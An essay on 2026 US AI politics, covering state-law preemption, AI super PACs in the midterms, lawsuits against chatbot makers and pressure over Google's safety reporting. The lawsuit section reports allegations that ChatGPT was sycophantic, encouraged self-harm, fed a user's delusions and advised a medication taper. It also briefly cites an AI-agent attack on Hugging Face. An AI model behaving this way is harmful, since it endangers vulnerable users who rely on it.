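Technology companies have asked Congress to limit state AI laws. *Preemption* means that a federal law or order blocks states from making their own rules on a subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against broad preemption of state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

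In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. For three years, their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but let them keep regulating how people use it. It borrowed SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk. It also restored the independent audits that California had dropped, requiring them every six months, and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit requirement would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

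The draft was stronger than SB 53 on paper, but outside groups still opposed it. Demand Progress and more than 130 other organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU, asked congressional leaders to reject it (Orlando Advocate, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*). In their letter, they argued that states were the only enforcers protecting the public from AI. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

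Supporters of preemption have a point when they worry about a patchwork of conflicting state AI laws, because states have passed different rules on deepfakes, hiring and privacy. But the draft left states free to regulate the use of AI, where the rules vary most, and froze laws on development, where New York had deliberately moved closer to California. Colin McGlynn, a policy adviser at Demand Progress's education fund, therefore overstated the case against the bill when he told the Orlando Advocate that it would stop state laws against threats such as deepfakes and harmful chatbots. Still, companies would probably have gone to court over where development ends and use begins.

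After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began reworking the bill, by then called the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. States could then go further than Congress, which the industry had hoped to prevent. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Trahan will still need some Republican votes.

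## Campaign money and the 2026 American midterm elections

In the dispute over state and federal AI law, two networks of super PACs spent money to influence who would sit in the next Congress. One wanted lighter rules and the other wanted stricter ones, and AI companies or their investors were major donors to both. The best-known candidates involved, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, had written their states' AI laws.

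### How a single-issue fund frightens legislators

Super PACs grew out of *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that, as the Brennan Center explains, struck down limits on supposedly independent election spending. A super PAC can't give money directly to a candidate and must name its donors. Some of those donors are nonprofits that don't name their own donors, so the original source of the money can stay hidden.

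Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, was a model for the AI networks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and giving generously to allies in both parties. A legislator gains little from writing a crypto bill that few voters care about, and could lose their seat if an outside group spends millions against them. The fund therefore only has to punish a few candidates for the others to notice.

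The advertisements don't need to mention the industry. One of the first from the AI industry's network praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and didn't refer directly to AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). This approach works best when voters have no strong feelings about the industry, because a candidate can boast of being targeted by an industry that voters dislike.

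### Two networks and their money

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. Its lead committee took in $50.3 million in 2025, according to the committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The network claimed to have raised $125 million that year, but NOTUS (2026) reports that this figure included affiliated super PACs and nonprofits.

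Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the group. It supports transparency rules for frontier companies and export controls on advanced chips, and opposes preemption of state laws, according to HR NEWS (2026). Scripps News reports that its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending its gift on elections. This condition has limited force because a gift that covers polling and events can free other money for advertisements. Anthropic's staff also gave directly. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $1 million from Dario Amodei. Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, gave $600,000 across the network's three super PACs.

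Press totals for the two networks differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million | Over $80 million |
| Total spending, as reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, from official filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
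| Largest item in those filings | $8.2 million against Bores | $15.0 million for Bores |

The fundraising claims come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and the spending totals come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The third row is the most reliable because it comes from records that the groups must file with the Federal Election Commission. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* adds up these records for one network. The other network's figure combines Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), on its Democratic arm, and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), on its Republican arm. The records leave out salaries, most nonprofit work and spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor.

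Neither network is very open about its finances. About four-fifths of the $29 million that Public First's two party arms had raised by September came from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer, a publication sympathetic to the cause, criticised this arrangement in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the commission that Think Big and American Mission, on the other side, had hidden whom they were paying. According to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026), the complaint alleged that over 90% of their spending went through newly formed Delaware companies.

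### The New York primary

Leading the Future's first target was Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House of Representatives. Its advertisements in December 2025 attacked him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. Public First eventually spent almost twice as much to help him. On 23 June Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%.

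The effect of the $8.2 million is unclear, because Lasher might have won anyway. He had endorsements from Governor Hochul, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and HR NEWS reports that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and Public First's $15 million could also explain the rise, though Public First might have spent much less if nobody had attacked Bores.

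Leading the Future didn't gain a friendly vote either, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But it did keep an experienced author of AI legislation out of Congress. Other legislators could conclude that writing an AI bill can bring $8 million of attacks, or that it can bring even more money in support.

### OpenAI's staff object

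The attack on Bores caused trouble inside OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, the company said in June that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations. Some staff were not satisfied, and seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC launched that month to counter groups like Leading the Future, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

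Others argued with Brockman on Slack. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on their messages. According to a summary of that article in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), staff warned of damage to OpenAI's reputation and of losing talent to Anthropic. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he told staff that he no longer would and called the matter "so much of a distraction". In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he wouldn't give again either.

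This is a more concrete result than the unspecified commitments on political activity that 80,000 Hours credits to OpenAI's employees. As in the 2023 board crisis, the employees could work elsewhere, and their request cost the company nothing. But the New York campaign had brought so much bad publicity that the donation was already easier to abandon. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The lost gift probably didn't affect the November elections, because Leading the Future finished them with just over $20 million unspent. It could matter more in 2028, when the network intends to spend again.

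### What the November results can show

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, according to NDTV Profit, compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future's higher win rate, at least 85% against 59%, does not by itself show a clear victory for the industry's side, because a win rate mostly measures how good a group is at picking winners.

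Suppose a fund backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 98% chance of winning, and eight underdogs, each with a 25% chance. It can expect about 41 wins (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2) even if nobody sees its advertisements. Suppose another fund backs 17 candidates who each have a 40% chance, and its advertisements raise that to 59%. It can expect ten wins, about three of them due to its advertisements (17 × 0.19 = 3.2). These chances are invented, and the actual results are consistent with Public First's money having added some wins or none.

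The actual spending looks a lot like the first fund. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) adds that most of the crypto and AI money that could have made a difference in November backed losers. The largest sum of AI money supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million on her, and she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Much of the money arrived in the last weeks because Graham was already in trouble, so her loss doesn't show that the advertisements hurt her.

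Safe seats also have competitive races, but in the primaries. Fox News reported that Leading the Future chose several primaries in reliably Republican districts, where outside money could decide the outcome. The effect of that money is hard to isolate even there, since Trump had endorsed two of the three candidates named in the report. One of those two, Aaron Flint, won his primary in Montana but lost the general election to a Democrat, although the report had described the district as reliably Republican.

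Wiener's race raises the same difficulty. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. He won, but he was already a prominent politician in San Francisco, which reliably elects Democrats, so the money could have mattered only against other Democrats. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, also won with Public First's help, in a much more competitive district. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing the California congressman Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 supporting the challenger who beat him. It could claim a better record than either large network, but in far fewer races.

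Political scientists have more useful evidence than any of these tallies. In a 2018 paper, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect, on average, on whom people chose in general elections. They found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found in 2022 that television advertising affects less prominent races more than presidential ones. This research suggests that Leading the Future was sensible to put $27.4 million into primaries, and that $5 million couldn't do much for Graham against a national swing.

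### Whether the money changed any policy

These studies measure votes, but a fund modelled on Fairshake also aims to change what legislators do after they win. The evidence that this works is mixed. Byron Donalds, the Florida Republican who received the $2 million, endorsed state AI regulation that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom Leading the Future had also backed heavily, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", which is closer to the network's position, though he may already have believed that.

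Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. He may be right about public votes on popular measures. But most bills die quietly in committee, and the industry's side only needs to stop them. Bills that legislators decide not to write leave no record, so fear of the industry's money could have a large effect that no one can measure.

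### Did AI become a partisan issue?

Before the campaign, Republican and Democratic voters largely agreed about AI. Republicans had been more worried in the Pew Research Center's earlier surveys, but by late 2025, Gold notes, Pew found nearly identical shares of both parties more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

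A year later, two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Neither party wins close to two-thirds of the national vote, so many of them must have voted Republican or for neither party. The issue's salience, or how much it weighs in people's votes, is less certain. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Yet HR NEWS reported shortly before the election that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote. These findings may differ because people often say a topic matters when a pollster asks about it directly.

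Democratic and Republican politicians diverged on AI more clearly than voters did. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned against data centres and the billionaires behind them. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". The Trump administration had sided with the industry and talked about beating China, a message that the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes thinks failed badly.

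However, some Republicans also criticize AI. Celeste Maloy, a congresswoman from Utah supported by Public First, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Doug Fiefia won a seat in Utah's state senate after months of public defiance over AI safety. Transformer (2026) quotes a leading figure in Trump's movement who called the industry's work one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". But Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. The Democratic wave therefore removed some of the Republicans safety advocates had hoped to work with.

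Safety campaigners probably didn't start this division. Their public warnings had been prominent since early 2023, and more than two years later the two parties' voters were equally worried. Public First deliberately funded both parties. Most of the anger in 2026 was about things that safety groups had done little to publicise, including electricity bills, jobs and local construction. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Safety advocates mostly benefited from a backlash that others had started, though the fight over Bores helped make AI billionaires into villains. Some Democrats also borrowed the advocates' arguments. Georgia's senator Jon Ossoff accused tech titans of building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

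*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) claims only that anger over data centres helped shape key races, and the evidence supports little more than that. The election does not show that AI caused Republicans to lose control of Congress, because a president's party usually loses seats in the midterms and Democrats also gained in races where AI hardly came up.

The alliance with the backlash has drawbacks. People who oppose a data centre because it raises their bills may be content if the company builds it somewhere else, which would not make the models any safer. And if strict AI rules come to look like a Democratic cause, as climate policy did, they will be harder to pass in a Senate where Democrats still need some Republican votes.

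### A cause with one main sponsor

Public First's dependence on Anthropic creates a separate problem. WYSU (2026) described the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic as spilling into politics in the Bores race, and Citation Needed's *Public First* notes suspicions that Anthropic is promoting rules that suit its business. Voters who distrust AI billionaires have little reason to make an exception for Anthropic's founders. Opponents can also dismiss a safety bill as one company's attempt to burden its competitors, even if independent researchers wrote it.

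Supporters can reply that the other side had far more money at the start and few other donors were ready to match it. Bores would otherwise have faced $8.2 million of attacks with much less help, and the next legislator to consider an AI bill would have seen that. This is a good reason to have taken the money in 2026, but a weaker reason to rely on it for long, because political groups, like charities, are tempted to go easy on their donors.

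Public First could show its independence by opposing Anthropic on something that matters to the company, such as Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Calvin criticised for overriding state laws. If Congress takes up a similar bill, voters could see whether Public First spends money against it.

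## Lawsuits against OpenAI and other chatbot makers

Campaigners who can't elect friendly legislators can still sue under existing laws. If they win, a court may award damages, which make future careless launches look more expensive, or issue an injunction, which orders a company to do something or to stop. Plaintiffs can also gain a lot without winning. In discovery, the pretrial stage, each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. A pending case can also delay a deal or worry investors. Companies often settle to avoid all this, and a settlement can include promises that no judge would have ordered, though its terms may stay secret.

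Most people who worry about AI can't bring such a case. In federal court a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Fear of a future disaster that would hurt everyone rarely counts. Plaintiffs also face limitation periods, deadlines for suing that usually start when the injury happens or when they should have noticed it. Someone who wants to sue over a broken promise may therefore lack standing until somebody has been hurt, and may miss the deadline if they wait for proof.

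### OpenAI's change of corporate form

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, because that is the state attorney general's job. Critics therefore lobbied the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. A coalition of more than fifty California nonprofits petitioned for an investigation. In April 2025 the open letter *Not For Private Gain*, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and former OpenAI employees, asked both officials to stop the restructuring.

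The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and the two attorneys general. That October the attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. However, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's power depends on directors being willing to overrule decisions they made on the company's board.

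The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed their approval and was in a hurry. The investment firm SoftBank could reportedly cut its funding by billions of dollars if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025. The campaigners gave the two offices legal arguments and made it embarrassing to approve the restructuring quietly. The campaigners deserve some credit, but supervising charities is part of an attorney general's job, and the two offices might have raised many of the same objections anyway.

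Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, took the same complaint to court in 2024. He sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity". In March 2025 the judge refused to freeze the restructuring while the case went on, and the trial began in Oakland in April 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and more than $100 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him.

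On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk had filed the federal suit in August 2024, so a three-year limit reached back only to August 2021, when the for-profit arm was already two years old. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he complained of "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He is right that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. But the deadline was reasonable, because by 2024 investors and staff had relied on the new structure for years.

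The attorneys general changed who can stop a model release. Musk's lawsuit, which went to a three-week trial, did not affect how OpenAI is run, but it produced evidence that legislators and other plaintiffs can use. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive testified, and former directors explained under oath why they had fired Altman in 2023, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. Court filings made public before the trial included Ilya Sutskever's account of a 52-page memo to the directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk.

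### What the case cost OpenAI's critics

Companies can also use discovery against their critics. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers in the Musk case sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner with a demand for his private messages about the California bill SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its opponents. That was a fair question, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, but messages about a state bill had little to do with it. Encode denied taking Musk's money.

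Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover his group after the dispute. Legal fees that are trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could close a charity of that size. OpenAI lost some goodwill among its own staff over the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and added that he might be risking his career by saying so.

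### Suits by families and victims

Families of people who died can show an injury much more easily. They mostly rely on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and on product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. That October she sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead, treating the app as a product for the claims about its design and declining to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Two months later, both companies settled with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.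 As a result, no jury decided her case and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had drawn him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025) and given him information about suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they pointed out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have interrupted conversations about self-harm in the same way. This helps their case because it suggests a safer design was available.

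Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). San Francisco's Superior Court has since grouped 12 cases, including the Raines', according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The table shows the last reported status of the main cases up to 1 December 2026.

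| Plaintiffs | Main allegation | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Character.AI's design contributed to a boy's death | Settled, January 2026 |
| Raine and 11 others | ChatGPT encouraged self-harm or delusions | Grouped in San Francisco; no verdict |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT fed delusions before he killed his mother and himself | Allowed to continue, April 2026 |
| Families in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | OpenAI failed to report a school shooter | Seven suits filed, April 2026 |
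| Victims of the Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT was defective and helped the gunman | OpenAI sought dismissal again, November 2026 |
| Florida | OpenAI hid risks and misled the public | In state court; injunction requested, September 2026 |
| Eight other states | Deceptive safety claims; harm to young users | Filed, October 2026 |
| California | Reckless testing led to the Hugging Face attack | Filed, November 2026 |

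The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the judge in the Soelberg case rejected OpenAI's argument that a related suit in state court should end the federal one. The judge didn't decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. More than a year after the Raines sued, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who still didn't know whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

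OpenAI argues in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company can't be liable when criminals use factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Plaintiffs can cite a June 2026 ruling in which a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a young user, whatever content she saw. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that AI plaintiffs will make the same distinction between design and content. They have an advantage because Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, fits badly when the company's own software writes the words. But most of what a chatbot does is produce words, so courts may find it harder to separate its design from its speech.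 Meta also expects to win on appeal, and a reversal could weaken the precedent.

### Changes before any verdict

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about helping people in distress, which is good evidence that the suit, or the press coverage around it, got the company's attention. OpenAI added parental controls about a month later and introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, in August 2026. These later changes are harder to credit to the lawsuits alone, because federal regulators opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025 and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. Character.AI faced the same pressures when it restricted minors.

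OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT in February 2026 is even weaker evidence. The plaintiffs had criticized that model, but companies routinely retire old models. Wan Bowen, a woman with epilepsy, died about a day before the withdrawal. Her parents allege that GPT-4o had given her a schedule for stopping her medicine, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

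### Whether liability reaches catastrophic risk

Some duties that courts might create in lawsuits by individual victims would also help against larger dangers. The Tumbler Ridge families say that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but never told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If courts decide that a company must report such a user, it would probably also have to report someone planning a biological attack.

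Damages are less useful against the worst disasters, because a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save society $10 billion on average, so it is well worth buying. But OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of the Musk trial, so the precaution would save its owners only about $0.85 billion on average, and liability alone wouldn't persuade them to pay for it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that reveal a catastrophic risk, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can.

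States can act before there are many victims, and in 2026 they began asking for restrictions on AI development itself. Florida sued OpenAI in June, after a review of the accused Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. His motion cited the Hugging Face attack and the resignation statement of Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days earlier, so the motion can't have caused that pause.

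The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a limit on models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The states rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community's health or safety. Both let a state sue before a catastrophe happens, but a judge would struggle to enforce "aligned with human values" when researchers don't agree on how to test for it. An order against OpenAI would also leave its rivals free to continue.

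California's suit is a better test of whether courts can deal with dangerous development. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who negotiated the 2025 restructuring terms, accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing experimental models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, and that OpenAI complained that it was being singled out for a problem all the major labs share. Bonta's case is less speculative than one about extinction because he can point to something that has already happened.

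He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. Claims like that carry a risk for safety advocates, because a company can avoid them by promising less. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, and lawyers for other companies may advise against ever making one.

### Rivals, insiders and slow courts

OpenAI told the jury that Musk was suing to help his own competing company, xAI. A judge dismissed xAI's separate claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and xAI appealed. Musk's companies' antitrust suit over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone is due for trial in March 2027, as Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports. Documents that a rival uncovers are just as useful whatever its motives, but nonprofits that support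 its case give the company it is suing a reason to investigate those nonprofits.

Attorneys general are politicians, so they have motives of their own. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight October plaintiffs were Republicans. Bonta is a Democrat, so the suits come from both parties.

Some people inside the companies may see lawsuits as harassment and stop talking to the groups behind them. Lawyers may also tell safety staff to put fewer doubts in writing, because a plaintiff could quote them later. This is a serious drawback, though nobody seems to have measured it. On the other hand, an executive who knows that a jury may read a written warning has a reason to take it seriously. Insiders also don't always side with their company. Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case arguing that the nonprofit should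 keep control. Weak suits help least, since they annoy the same people and usually end before discovery produces much evidence.

Courts are also slow compared with AI development, as tobacco litigation shows. American smokers and their families began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s and won almost nothing for about forty years. In the 1990s, leaked documents revealed how much the industry had known, and states sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998, 46 states settled for an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, with limits on marketing to young people. The chatbot cases have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI only 20 months after Garcia filed the first major suit over a chatbot-related death. State attorneys general had also just gained experience from pursuing child-safety claims against Meta. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports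 that Meta offered $18 billion to settle those claims and that Florida and New Mexico rejected the offer. But smoking harmed people gradually, so tobacco plaintiffs could lose for decades and try again, while people who fear a sudden AI catastrophe can't count on having that much time.

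## Public criticism and pressure campaigns over company safety promises

Unlike plaintiffs, campaigners can challenge a broken safety promise without proving an injury or meeting a court's deadline. In a typical corporate campaign, they find a company's public promise, document a breach, and demand something the company could plausibly agree to. Then they make refusal more damaging by bringing in the press, customers, staff or investors.

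Campaigners who start from a company's own promise don't have to argue for the standard, because the company has already accepted it. Modest demands help too, since managers can publish a missing report within weeks, but almost none would close the business because of a petition. Managers also need some reason to think that giving in will end the pressure, so campaigners have to be willing to stop.

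### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, Google and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment. On 25 March 2025, Google made its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, free for anyone to use without publishing anything about its safety tests.

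Google's head of product for Gemini said the release was "experimental" and that a safety report would follow the full launch. But according to TIME, the company had already offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called such delays "particularly disappointing" from companies that had volunteered to publish these reports. Google didn't tell Nolan and Kahn whether British or American government testers had seen the model.

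Google then published the report in stages. It released a short model card, which describes a model and its tests, 22 days after the model's release. On 28 April it added 17 pages of results, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the critical level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

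On 30 June, about 60 people staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office, in what was then PauseAI's biggest protest. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands: that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. All three were easy to meet. However, the same page says PauseAI's ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development, so Google had little reason to expect that meeting the demands would end the protests.

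PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their representatives. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, repeated the demands on 29 August with 63 signatures from MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its checks included testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google, which had avoided the question for more than four months, also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release, and named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

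PauseAI's dossier *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating its promise to explain the role of governments. That seems about right. Google says it ran tests before the release, and the commitments set no deadline for publishing them. They also called for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving the institute late access didn't clearly break them, although a test after release can't keep a dangerous model from the public. Google's months of silence about whether a government had tested the model at all are much harder to defend.

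### What changed in later releases

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing safety results alongside it in November 2025, though thezvi complained that the outside testers were still anonymous. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among them. Anthropic had already given more detail. Its entry in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) named both Apollo and the AI Security Institute, and gave the date the institute got access.

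The demand about deployment also made some progress. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It allows an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. A release to hundreds of millions of free users is unlikely to fit that description. But the framework says only that Google "may" involve governments where appropriate. The timetable became less important in January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each release.

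PauseAI can claim only part of the credit. Google had said by 2 April that a report was coming, and it published detailed results two months before the protest. Reporters had already asked most of the campaigners' questions, and lawmakers in California and Europe were moving towards compulsory disclosure. The clearest result of the letter is the answer Google gave TIME, though getting it took a journalist whom Google didn't want to ignore.

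### Scorecards and document collections

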